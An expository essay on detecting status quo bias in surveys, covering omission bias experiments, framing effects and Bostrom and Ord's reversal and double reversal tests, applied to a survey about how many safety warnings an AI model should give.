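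In a further experiment on choices, fifty people worked through nine versions of five problems, each with a trade-off, such as two insurance policies with different deductibles. The versions varied which option was current and which would result from inaction. If inaction leads to policy B in two versions, but A is current in one and B in the other, anyone who answers them differently must be responding to which policy is current (or answering carelessly). If B is current in both versions and only the result of inaction differs, anyone who changes their answer must be responding to that difference.

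People gave the same answer in roughly three quarters of these comparisons. When only the result of inaction differed, 72% of the changes in people's answers favoured inaction. When only the current option differed, 51% of the changes favoured it, about what chance would produce. The effort of responding can't explain the preference for inaction, because people had to press a key to record inaction too.

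When both options required action, the current option still had some influence, as 62% of the changed answers favoured it. Attachment to the current state may therefore be real but weaker than the reluctance to act, and easiest to detect when nobody can avoid acting. In a third experiment, people filled in a number that would make two options equally attractive, and describing one option as current did not change the number. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias explains at least part of the status quo bias that others had found.

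People sometimes defend the preference for inaction by saying that they aren't responsible for harms they merely allow. Ritov and Baron cite philosophers and psychologists who reply that someone who knew they could have prevented the harm had the option to do so, and that what matters is which options they had.

The participants in these experiments had no time to get used to the situations they read about. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with frequent outages, who ranked six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply ranked their own combination first, as did 58% of those with a poor supply. Fewer than 6% of each group preferred what the other group had. Reluctance to act is a poor explanation, because ranking another combination first would have taken no more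 action. But unlike the participants in the experiments, some customers may have had time to get used to outages, which would make their preference real.

### The Moral Machine

An early survey about AI behaviour included a measure of people's preference for inaction. In 2016, researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, visitors chose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions.

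Awad and colleagues measured the preference for inaction by how much more often visitors spared a group when this meant staying on course than when it meant swerving. The preference was positive but small, much weaker than the preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Visitors had to click to choose either outcome, so this preference was about the car's inaction rather than their own. Not intervening also kept the car on its current path, so the measure combined a reluctance to intervene with any attachment to that path. Separating the two would have required different dilemmas, such as one in which the car is already turning and will keep turning unless its software intervenes.

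### The disease problem

The most famous experiment on wording is in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

| Wording | Certain option | Risky option |
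| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

The programmes are the same in both rows. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and both programmes save 200 people on average.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral *reference point*, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. The same pattern makes people prefer the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. Losing 600 people feels less than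 one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for certain.

The wording changes the reference point. For "saved", it is the 600 deaths expected if nobody acts, and for "die", it is the present, when nobody has died yet. These two reference points match the two meanings of "status quo", but the experiment is not by itself evidence of status quo bias, because neither programme is already in place and doing nothing isn't one of the choices. A person could show the full reversal without preferring existing arrangements at all.

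There are other explanations. Giuliani and colleagues point to evidence that some people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so to them the two versions don't describe the same facts. They also cite studies in which the reversal tended to disappear when the certain option mentioned both the people saved and the people not saved.

Giuliani and colleagues then combined this problem, and a similar one about money, with pre-selected answers. Across 960 people, the share of risky choices was 36% with gain wording and 62% with loss wording. It was 45% with nothing pre-selected, 44% when the certain option was pre-selected and 57% when the risky one was. The wording and the default mostly worked independently, so controlling one won't remove the effect of the other.

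Wording can also change the task. Chandrashekar and Fillon had 1,072 people pick between a job with more pay and a job with more vacation. When asked which job to choose, 69% preferred the one with more vacation, compared with 54% when asked which to reject. A person who rates AI answers by marking the worse of two may therefore produce different data from one who marks the better. The study also varied the default, which had a weaker effect on the choice of job and no detectable effect on a choice between medicines. The default was both the person's current option and the pre-selected answer, so we can't tell from those results which of the two mattered.

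### The three changes in the warnings survey

Suppose that a developer asks people to choose between the current 10 warnings and 5.

To test the effect of a pre-selected answer, the developer tells everyone that 10 is the current value, then ticks 10 for some people, 5 for others and nothing for the rest. If ticking an answer increases its support, the developer can run further versions to find out why. Telling people that a coin flip decided the tick should weaken any implied recommendation. If everyone has to click an answer before continuing, even to keep the ticked one, accepting the default no longer saves effort.

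To test the effect of inaction, the developer removes the ticks. Half of the participants read that the number will stay at 10 unless engineers change it, and the other half read that a scheduled update will cut it to 5 unless engineers cancel it. The current number is 10 in both versions. Participants might infer from a scheduled update that someone has decided 5 is better, so the developer should explain in the question that the cut is an accidental side effect of other work. Varying the current number as well would pair each current number with each result of inaction, as some versions of the double reversal test do.

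To test the effect of wording, the survey could present the same figures in two ways. One version might say that 90 of every 100 risky requests get a warning under the current setting and that 80 would under the lower one. The other would say that 10 go without a warning now and that 20 would under the lower setting. If support for 5 is lower with the second version, people are responding to the wording. The final survey could give everyone both sets of figures.

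Several of these influences may be at work together, so the developer should compare the size of each shift. Combined with a label swap, the results would point to different explanations:

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Support follows the current number, with nothing ticked and action required for either number | Attachment to the current state |
| Support follows the number that results from inaction, even if it is new | Reluctance to act |
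| Support follows the ticked number, but not when everyone has to click | Low effort or inattention |
| Support follows the ticked number, but not when people know a coin flip chose it | Implied recommendation |
| Support changes between gain and loss wording, whichever number is current | Wording |

As in any label swap, the first pattern points to attachment only if people have the same evidence about both settings.

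## The reversal test as a survey question

The *reversal test* needs only one version of a survey, whereas label swaps and changed defaults need at least two because they compare people who saw different versions. Anyone who thinks that a change would make things worse is also asked about the opposite change. If they reject that too, they have to explain why the current value is better than the values on either side of it.

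Bostrom and Ord devised the test for a debate about human enhancement. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method. They worry that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask these opponents whether it would be good to safely lower intelligence. They expect most to say no, though they did not run a survey. Someone who opposes both changes would be saying that human intelligence is already about right, which is surprising to believe without a reason.

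### The argument behind the test

A *local optimum* is a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. With that definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a quantity can take many values, only a few of them are local optima.
2. Unless something has pushed the current value towards one of those few, it is unlikely to be one.
3. A person who thinks that a small rise and a small fall would both be bad is treating the current value as a local optimum.
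4. That person therefore owes a reason. If they can't give one, there are grounds to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a report on longer lifespans by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council had many qualms about extending life, and briefly wondered whether people already live too long. It wrote that it would not favour shorter lives, but also that the present average was not ideal. Bostrom and Ord wanted to know why, if the average was not ideal, longer and shorter lives would both be worse.

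The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much. Someone who opposes an increase in parental control but would welcome a decrease doesn't have to explain why the current level is best, so Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel's view may pass the reversal test.

They also make the stronger claim that if people's considered judgments change after the test, status quo bias must have affected the earlier ones. I don't think this follows. The reversed question might remind someone of a consideration they had missed, or they might back down because rejecting both changes looks foolish. A comparison group given the same time to reconsider, but no reversed question, would show how many people change their minds anyway.

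### Three questions about warnings

For the assistant that gives 10 unrequested safety warnings per 100 requests, a survey could ask:

1. If the assistant gave 15 warnings instead of 10, would users be better off, worse off or about the same?
2. If it gave 5 instead of 10, would users be better off, worse off or about the same?
3. (For anyone who answers "worse off" twice.) Why is 10 better for users than both 5 and 15?

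Suppose someone would, on the merits, rate a fall to 5 as 1 point better than the present and a rise to 15 as 3 points worse, but attachment to the current number makes them take 2 points off any change. They now rate the fall at −1 and the rise at −5, so they reject both. The same is true of anyone who has one favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it, if their attachment is strong enough to turn "better" into "worse".

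The third answer needs reasons against changing the number in either direction. "People will miss dangers" is a reason not to drop to 5, but it is also a reason to go up to 15. A full answer would also include a reason why extra warnings stop helping at around 10, perhaps because 10 covers nearly all the risky requests and any more would go to harmless ones.

Even when people explain their answer fully, the reasons they give may not be what led them to reject both changes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The annotators missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. A sound reason can still help a developer decide how many warnings to use, even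 if it didn't lead to the person's choice, but the developer can't assume that people who give sound reasons are free of status quo bias.

### Four ways to answer the challenge

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons someone might give for rejecting both changes to intelligence, and argue that none of them succeeds.

**Evolution may already have found the best value.** If a larger or smaller heart, relative to the body, had helped people survive, natural selection would probably have produced one. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but not for intelligence. Modern life makes different demands, such as reading and abstract reasoning. Some old trade-offs have also eased, because food is now plentiful enough to fuel a larger brain and caesarean sections make a baby's head size less of a constraint. Evolution may never have produced the right combination of mutations. It also favours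 traits that spread genes, which aren't always traits that make people's lives go well.

**The drawbacks of changing may outweigh the benefits.** Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and parents might struggle with children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that these are one-time problems, while the benefits last. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and many clever children already have less clever parents. But they admit that nobody can weigh every drawback exactly, so people would fall back on intuitions that may be biased. Partly for this reason, they also propose a two-stage version of the test.

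The warnings survey is only about users, so the cost of retraining the assistant doesn't justify answering "worse off" twice. A separate question can cover whether a change is worth making.

**A change might turn out badly.** A person may suspect that a better value exists but fear ending up with a worse one. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as losses. If a change has an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 10, it loses 3 on average, which is a reason to keep the current value. If the possible loss is also 4, the average is zero, and uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid the change.

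They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) is less sure that the tribe would gain so much. Its members would probably live longer, but Clarke sees no good reason to think they would be happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as those in industrial ones.

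Clarke also distinguishes the side effects of a successful enhancement from the damage done by an attempt that backfires. The same distinction helps interpret people's reasons for rejecting changes to the number of warnings. Botched retraining could hurt users whether the developer was trying to increase or reduce warnings, so fear of it can explain why someone rejects both changes. Missing dangers is a side effect of successfully cutting warnings, so the fear that users will miss them explains only why someone rejects a reduction.

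**We may have duties only to particular people.** On some moral views, we should aim to benefit only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. We would then have no general duty to create cleverer people, and perhaps none to turn ourselves into very different people. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would approve of deliberately selecting embryos with severe intellectual disabilities. Whatever makes that wrong may also count in favour of selecting for higher intelligence. It would also be foolish for someone who already exists to make themselves less intelligent by eating lead paint, and nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up, although growing up changes them profoundly.

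Changing the number of warnings doesn't create or replace anybody, so this argument has little direct bearing on it. But a developer might count only its existing users. They have stayed with an assistant that gives 10 warnings, while people who wanted far more or far fewer may have left, so 10 could be close to the best number for those who remain.

These four reasons aren't the only possible ones. Some philosophers also hold that existing things can have a value that their replacements would lack.

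### When user ratings set the current number

The argument from evolution has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose the developer tried 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 warnings with different groups of users, and kept 10 because it earned the best ratings. The second premise of the reversal test then fails, because the developer's trials moved the number towards a local optimum, and people who reject both 5 and 15 warnings may be right.

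Bostrom and Ord list conditions under which the argument from evolution would succeed. Each has an equivalent for warnings:

| Condition for a human trait | Equivalent for the number of warnings |
| --- | --- |
| The trait plays the same role today as when humans evolved | Today's users ask for the same kinds of advice as the users in the tests |
| The trade-offs are the same | Warnings are as long as before, and the model is no better at spotting risky requests |
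| Evolution had time to find the best value | The developer tried enough numbers, with enough users |
| The trait affects well-being as it once affected reproduction | The number that earns the best ratings also serves users best |

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often give ratings without holding a real opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The number of warnings that annotators rate highest might similarly depend on whose ratings the developer kept.

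Steadily improving scores don't settle the matter either. In another experiment, Wu trained a reward model on data with half the preference labels randomly reversed, which left it nothing useful to learn. Wu then used it to select the best of up to 64 answers. As the number of answers increased, its scores for the selected answers rose, but scores from a reward model trained on the original labels showed essentially no improvement.

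Respondents may reject both an increase and a decrease only because they assume the developer tested the current number. To check, the developer could describe an imaginary assistant and tell some respondents that its number came from extensive user tests, and others that an engineer picked a round figure. If far fewer people in the second group reject both changes, many of those who did so in the first group were relying on the tests.

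### Why both answers must come from the same person

Suppose that 60% of people say a rise to 15 would leave users worse off, and 60% say the same about a fall to 5. It is tempting to conclude that 60% think 10 is about right. In fact, the share who reject both changes could be anywhere from 20% to 60%:

| View | If the two groups overlap as little as possible | If they overlap completely |
| --- | --- | --- |
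| Reject both changes | 20% | 60% |
| Reject only the rise | 40% | 0% |
| Reject only the fall | 40% | 0% |
| Reject neither | 0% | 40% |

Between 20% and 60% of people belong to both groups. The overlap is at least 20% because the two groups of 60% add up to 120%, and it can't be larger than either group.

In the middle column, a majority rejects each change, but at most a fifth of the people reject both and so need to explain their answers. The others may disagree about whether the number should rise or fall. If 40% want more warnings and 40% want fewer, 10 may remain as a compromise even if nobody is attached to it. A developer looking only at the totals couldn't distinguish this from a population in which 60% reject both changes. Asking half the people about the rise and the other half about the fall would leave the same problem.

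As with label swaps, a person who sees both questions may guess their purpose, and someone who has rejected a rise might accept a fall just to avoid looking biased. Putting unrelated questions between the two should help too.

The paired answers can also reveal people who favour change too readily. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann, 2020) contrasts status quo bias with an opposite bias towards progress. Someone who says that 5 and 15 would both be better than 10 believes that the developer chose an unusually bad number. That belief needs explaining as much as a rejection of both alternatives does.

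### False alarms

A person can reject both changes without being attached to the current number of warnings, because some people tend to respond negatively whatever the question is. This could have happened if the survey had asked "Should the assistant give more warnings?" and "Should it give fewer?", with only yes and no as answers. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists this tendency among nine common response styles, and reports that such styles are stable enough for researchers to measure and control for. A developer could add a few unrelated questions to which "no" would be an odd answer, and see whether the people who reject both changes also say no to those.

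Indifferent people can produce the same pattern. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* presents four experiments with 1,008 German adults on why people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The experiments supported the explanation that people with no strong view say no to both questions. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* likewise concludes that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into answers to the two questions. A person who says no to both more warnings and fewer warnings may therefore mean "I don't mind", which the version with an "about the same" option lets them say.

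One way to check for habitual no-saying is to flip the question, so that someone who rejects the change has to say yes ("Would 15 warnings be worse than 10?"). *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) explains why one flip isn't enough. Someone who answers no is choosing a word, a verdict and a position on the page at once. Any of these could be why answers change after the flip, and two effects may have cancelled out if answers stay the same.

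Huang varied these features separately in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier AI models. Several of the newest models seemed almost unbiased when Huang merely flipped the question, but they still leaned towards a particular verdict. Huang also measured the models' views with a graded scale, and had them state decisions in their own words for a separate model to classify. The two methods gave largely consistent results. A developer could likewise use a scale from "much worse" to "much better" and let a sample of people answer freely.

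These findings are about AI models, and the problem may be smaller in people. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared people with older models on moral dilemmas and found that most of the models tended to answer no, while people did not. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between yes and no answers on everyday dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. Habitual no-saying therefore deserves more attention when developers use AI models as raters.

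Large steps between the options create another kind of false alarm. Suppose people's favourite numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and everyone prefers whichever number is closer to their favourite. If the current number is 10 and the survey asks about 5 and 15, the quarter of people whose favourites lie between 7.5 and 12.5 will reject both, even though none of them is attached to the current number. If the survey asked about 9 and 11 instead, only the 5% with favourites between 9.5 and 10.5 would reject both.

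Few people can judge whether 11 warnings would be worse than 10, so with smaller steps many will answer "about the same". A developer could keep the larger steps and estimate the false alarms by asking a separate group, who haven't been told the current number, to name their favourite number. If 25% of this group name a number between 7.5 and 12.5, but 45% of people in the main survey reject both changes, the remaining 20 percentage points need another explanation. This estimate is rough, because some people like 15 much more than 5 even though both are equally far from their favourite, and regular users may have picked up their favourite from the assistant.

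The reversal test gives a false alarm when people have a considered preference for about 10 warnings, even if the proposed changes are small. To detect this, the developer can change the current number by describing an assistant that gives 20 warnings to other people and asking them whether 15 or 25 would be better. Someone who wants about 10 will prefer 15, whereas someone attached to whatever number is current will reject both changes. This adds a label swap to the reversal test, so people need equally good evidence about every number.

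### Misses

The test can also miss attachment to the status quo that shows in only one direction. For example, a respondent might not care how many warnings an assistant gives, but dislike removing any of the current 10. They would answer "about the same" when asked about 15 and "worse off" when asked about 5. Because they rejected only one change, they would never reach the question about reasons. Yet they would have seen no need for 10 warnings if the assistant had given 5 from the start. A label swap could reveal the effect in a group of such people.

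The survey question can also miss a weak attachment to the status quo. Suppose a person thinks a rise from 10 to 15 would be 3 points better on its merits, but takes off 2 points because it departs from current practice. They still answer "better off", as they would have without the attachment. If they were rating the two numbers on a scale, though, the developer would record a gap of 1 point instead of 3. The developer could detect this by comparing average ratings when 10 is labelled as current with those when 15 is, provided the label affects ratings at all.

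### Objections and limits

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also argues that they overlook a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. A developer running a survey therefore shouldn't make people pick from a fixed list of the four reasons, because good reasons may fall outside it. The developer also shouldn't treat a blank answer as proof of bias, because someone with 30 seconds per question may have a good reason but not manage to put it into words.

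The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to making defenders of the status quo justify their position. In Nordmann's view, people who want action on a problem such as global warming have to produce evidence, while Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from anyone who declines to prepare for a speculative future. Nordmann compares this to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. Clarke finds the comparison misplaced because creationists are evading overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no similarly strong evidence that opposing enhancement is right.

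Nordmann also denies that a human being is a collection of separate quantities that someone could optimise one by one without changing the rest. On this view, people can decline to raise intelligence without believing its current level is ideal, because they reject adjusting people in this way.

The number of warnings is easier to treat as a separate quantity than intelligence is, but the objection still partly applies. A person might reject both 5 and 15 warnings because they want 10 *better* ones, shorter and attached to the requests that need them. They are dissatisfied with the assistant, but the survey gives them no way to say what they would change. Researchers could add a question about whether respondents would rather change something else about the warnings.

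Bostrom and Ord concede several limits. One is that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow range is. Halving the number of warnings, or raising it by half, is a large change, so rejecting both changes in the example is weaker evidence of status quo bias than rejecting two smaller ones would be.

Sometimes the current value is a local optimum *because* it is current. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's current heights, and extra height brings no obvious benefit, so it may be best to leave height alone. They also note that if a person has the average level of welfare in their society, making them either better or worse off increases inequality. The same could be true of warnings if users move between several assistants that all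 give 10 and benefit from knowing what to expect. Changing one assistant in either direction would then make it less predictable.

The test also concerns consequences, and people may have other moral objections. Someone might oppose fewer warnings because the company promised to keep them, and oppose more because repeated warnings treat adults like children. They could hold both objections without thinking that 10 produces the best results. The survey's questions about whether users would be "better off" don't cover such objections, so a developer that cares about them has to ask about them separately.

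Finally, the test needs a quantity that can move in two directions. Whether an assistant should warn users at all before discussing a medicine is a yes-or-no choice. If it now warns them, the only possible change is to stop, with no opposite change to ask about. A label swap still works for such choices. Another approach is to reverse the whole scenario, as researchers have done in surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people pleasant but unreal experiences.

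## The double reversal test as a sequence of scenarios

Someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease can answer the reversal test by arguing that any change would cost too much or be too risky. Bostrom and Ord added a *double reversal test* to deal with such answers. In it, people judge whether to offset an outside change, and then whether to undo the offset once that change disappears.

### The poisoned water

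Bostrom and Ord imagine that a hazardous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The chemical will cause mild brain damage, making everyone slightly less intelligent. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel out the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should surely take it.

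Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish. People's brains will gradually recover, and because the therapy is permanent, everyone will end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by pouring more poison into the water or performing brain surgery on the whole population.

With an invented scale on which intelligence starts at 100, the story runs like this:

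| Stage | Effect of the chemical | Effect of the therapy | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the poisoning | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned, without the therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poisoned, with the therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| After the chemical vanishes | 0 | +5 | 105 |

People would also have reached 105 by taking the therapy when the water was clean. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who welcomes 105 at the end of the story should also welcome a rise from 100 to 105 at the beginning.

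The general test is for people who think that raising and lowering some quantity would both be bad. It asks them two questions:

1. A natural factor is about to move the quantity in one direction. Would it be good to intervene to keep it where it is?
2. Later, that factor is about to disappear. Would it be good to reverse the intervention?

If someone answers yes and then no, Bostrom and Ord see a "strong prima facie case" (one that stands unless rebutted) that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor. They also suggest applying the test to lifespan. If people slowed ageing to offset an environmental threat, and the threat then disappeared, should they take up heavy smoking to keep their lives the same length?

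Few people seem to have used the test. Clarke observed in 2016 that no philosopher appeared to have applied it in a published article or book, and no later survey seems to have asked its two questions. Bostrom did ask his interviewer both questions on the podcast Bioethics Bites. The interviewer said "Yes, definitely" to the therapy, assuming it carried no huge risks, and called adding poison "bizarre".

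Bostrom and Ord expect people to answer this way, but the second question is loaded, because poison, brain surgery and heavy smoking are all repellent ways to get back to the old level. A person could refuse to poison a reservoir without having any view on whether higher intelligence would be good. A survey should describe a way back to the old level that people don't find objectionable in itself.

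### Two senses of the status quo

In the water case, if nobody acts, intelligence falls at the first stage and rises at the second. Keeping it at its current level therefore requires action at both stages, first the therapy and then the poison.

A person who cared only about keeping the current level would therefore act both times, and a person who cared only about not intervening would never act. Someone who accepts the therapy but refuses the poison fits neither description. A natural explanation is that they think more intelligence is better than less.

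Bostrom and Ord also think that the second answer already takes transition costs and risk into account. When the chemical vanishes, schools will have to adapt to cleverer children, just as they would if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning. A cleverer society is equally unpredictable in both cases, and people change by the same amount. If someone considers all this and still wouldn't stop the rise, they have judged that its benefits are worth the costs and risks, so they can't use the same costs and risks to reject the original enhancement.

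### A sequence about warnings

In the warnings example, a survey first asks whether users would be worse off seeing 5 warnings instead of 10, and whether they would be worse off seeing 20. Respondents who say yes to both then read two scenarios:

1. A fault in users' phones starts hiding half of the warnings. The assistant still sends 10, but users see only 5. Should the developer send 20, so that users still see 10?
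2. The developer has been sending 20, and users have been seeing 10. The phone maker is now about to repair the fault, after which users will see all 20. Should the developer cut back to sending 10?

Cutting back is a routine change of settings, so it avoids the problem with the poison. But "the current number" becomes ambiguous, because the assistant is sending 20 while users see 10. Nebel notes that what counts as the status quo can depend on the criterion, since a Coca-Cola drinker may care more about keeping the brand than the taste. Someone attached to the number sent would leave it at 20, whereas someone attached to the number seen would cut back. The survey should make clear that the question is about the number users see.

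There are four possible patterns of answers:

| Offset the fault? | Cut back after the repair? | What the answers suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The respondent prefers 10 to 5 and would accept 20, despite having said that 20 would be worse than 10 |
| Yes | Yes | The respondent wants users to see 10, either on its merits or because it is the current number |
| No | No | The respondent is reluctant to intervene, or doesn't care much about the number |
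| No | Yes | The respondent seems to want fewer warnings, despite having said that 5 would be worse than 10 |

Bostrom and Ord's argument is about the first row. They accept that the second can be reasonable, as in their example of human height. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, it might be worth giving people growth hormone. Once the threat had passed, it might be right to stop the hormone. The developer would need to vary which number is current to find out whether respondents in the second row prefer 10 or are attached to the current number.

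One worry about the water case is that enhancing people directly might set a precedent for further enhancement, while repairing damage would not. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then by recovery. By the end, people are far more intelligent than they are today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should have refused the therapy or prevented the recovery at any point.

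In the equivalent series for warnings, the number users see per 100 requests would rise from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80. Nearly everyone would presumably choose to reduce the number at some step. A developer could ask respondents where they would first do so, to get a rough idea of how many warnings they consider too many.

### Does leaving 20 in place mean that it was better all along?

Bostrom and Ord would infer that respondents who don't cut back should have welcomed a rise from 10 to 20 in the first place. This doesn't follow if cutting back has a cost. Let B be the net benefit to users of seeing 20 warnings instead of 10, including any trouble they have adjusting. Let U be the cost of cutting back, and C the cost of raising the number originally. Someone who weighs only these things will

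leave 20 in place if B > −U

raise the number from 10 to 20 if B > C

If B is −1 and U is 2, users are slightly worse off with 20 warnings, but cutting back isn't worth the trouble. If B is 1 and C is 3, users are better off with 20, but raising the number wouldn't have been worth the trouble. That trouble doesn't show up in the sequence because the developer has already gone through it to deal with the fault.

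Christian Weidemann raised a related objection in 2009. Weidemann accepted that the double reversal test is sometimes useful, but argued that it can confuse the issue, because for many enhancements the practical ethical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. Bostrom and Ord's test does account for the disruption of living with the result, such as changes to schools, because this arises in both scenarios. But it leaves out the risk and expense of the intervention itself. These matter little if the therapy is as safe and affordable as Bostrom and Ord stipulate, but they could matter a lot if the developer would have to retrain and retest an assistant.

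Respondents may also think that making a change is morally different from allowing one. Bostrom and Ord concede that this could distinguish the scenarios, and claim only that the consequences are the same. Respondents who are asked what the developer *should* do may consider more than consequences.

In fact, a respondent can give the answers Bostrom and Ord are looking for while believing that 20 is worse than 10. Suppose that someone thinks seeing 10 warnings is 6 points better than seeing 5, and 1 point better than seeing 20. They also add 1 point for keeping what users currently see, and take off 3 points for having to act:

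| Action | Merits | Keeping the current number | Having to act | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset the fault, so users see 10 instead of 5 | +6 | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| Cut back after the repair, so users see 10 instead of 20 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

This person offsets the fault but doesn't cut back. Bostrom and Ord would infer that 20 was better all along, but the person merely thinks cutting back would improve things too little to justify acting. In Ritov and Baron's experiments, the result of inaction influenced people's choices more than the current option did, so this is a serious possibility.

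Whether it is a mistake to take off 3 points for acting is a separate question. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, a reply to Bostrom and Ord, argues that failing to explain an omission that preserves the status quo isn't indisputable evidence of an error. Even if reluctance to act is an error, it doesn't support the claim that 20 is better. Bostrom told Bioethics Bites that knowing exactly why people have status quo bias would make him much more confident about these arguments. If part of the reason is reluctance to act, the second answer in the sequence may be biased too.

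Another possible explanation is adaptation: people in the water case would have got used to having had the therapy, even though the chemical had hidden its effects, and might then feel less uncomfortable about letting their intelligence rise. Bostrom and Ord reply that this is possible in principle but unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, and that it couldn't be a sufficient reason to oppose enhancement.

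Their reply works fairly well for the warnings sequence, since users never saw 20 warnings while the fault lasted and so couldn't have got used to them. But Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, objects that the test treats the present as a fixed point on a scale, when people are constantly adapting and changing the world around them. If the fault lasted for years, the developer might have shortened the warnings, and users might have learned to skim them. Seeing 20 warnings could then be fine after the repair even if it would have been worse than seeing 10 before the fault. A fault that lasts only a week would avoid most of this problem.

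Birch also objects that the test puts different kinds of outcome on a single scale. For example, users may miss dangers if there are too few warnings and stop reading if there are too many. This is less of a problem for the second question, because respondents can compare 10 warnings directly with 20, however they weigh the two harms.

Finally, respondents may only want to look consistent. Someone who has just approved of sending 20 may be unwilling to reverse that decision. Another person may notice that they acted to keep 10 the first time and feel obliged to do so again. These pressures push in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. To check for this effect, the developer could give a separate group only the second scenario and describe the earlier decision as something the developer had already done.

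### Four groups instead of one sequence

A cleaner design would replace the story with four randomly assigned groups. The developer would vary how many warnings users see now and how many they will see if nobody acts, then ask every group the same question: "Which would be better for users, 10 warnings or 20?"

Everyone reads that a phone update is coming. For some groups, it won't affect the warnings. For the others, it will double or halve the number that users see, as an accidental side effect, unless the developer adjusts the assistant. All four groups also read that both numbers have had equally long trials, and that engineers can set either one in a few minutes. With 400 people per group, the results might be:

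| Group | Users now see | If nobody acts, users will see | Share who say 20 is better (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 42% |
| C | 20 | 10 | 36% |
| D | 20 | 20 | 48% |

Comparing A with C isolates the effect of the current number, because inaction leads to 10 in both. Support for 20 is 6 percentage points higher when users already see 20. The difference is also 6 points between B and D, where inaction leads to 20.

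Users now see 10 in both A and B, so comparing the two isolates the effect of what happens if nobody acts. Support for 20 is 12 points higher when inaction leads to 20. The difference is the same between C and D, where users now see 20. In this example, the result of inaction matters twice as much as the current number.

A and D differ in both respects, so the 18-point gap between them combines the two effects. An ordinary label swap also combines them if respondents assume that the current option will continue unless someone changes it.

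Each comparison between two groups has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a single 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two comparisons for each effect reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points. The 95% interval is roughly 1 to 11 points for the effect of the current number and 7 to 17 for the effect of inaction. The effect of the current number might also depend on whether inaction leads to 10 or to 20. But the standard error for the difference between those two effects is nearly 5 points, so a survey of this size would detect only a large difference.

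Group B is in the same position as respondents who reach the second question of the sequence. If a developer had asked only this group, it might have concluded that 42% of people think 20 is better. Group A's 30% isn't neutral either, because 10 is both the current number there and the result of doing nothing. Across all four groups, the two numbers have the same advantages, and the average is 39%. Since most people in every group prefer 10, the developer would have a reasonable case for keeping it, even though some judgments depend on the status quo.

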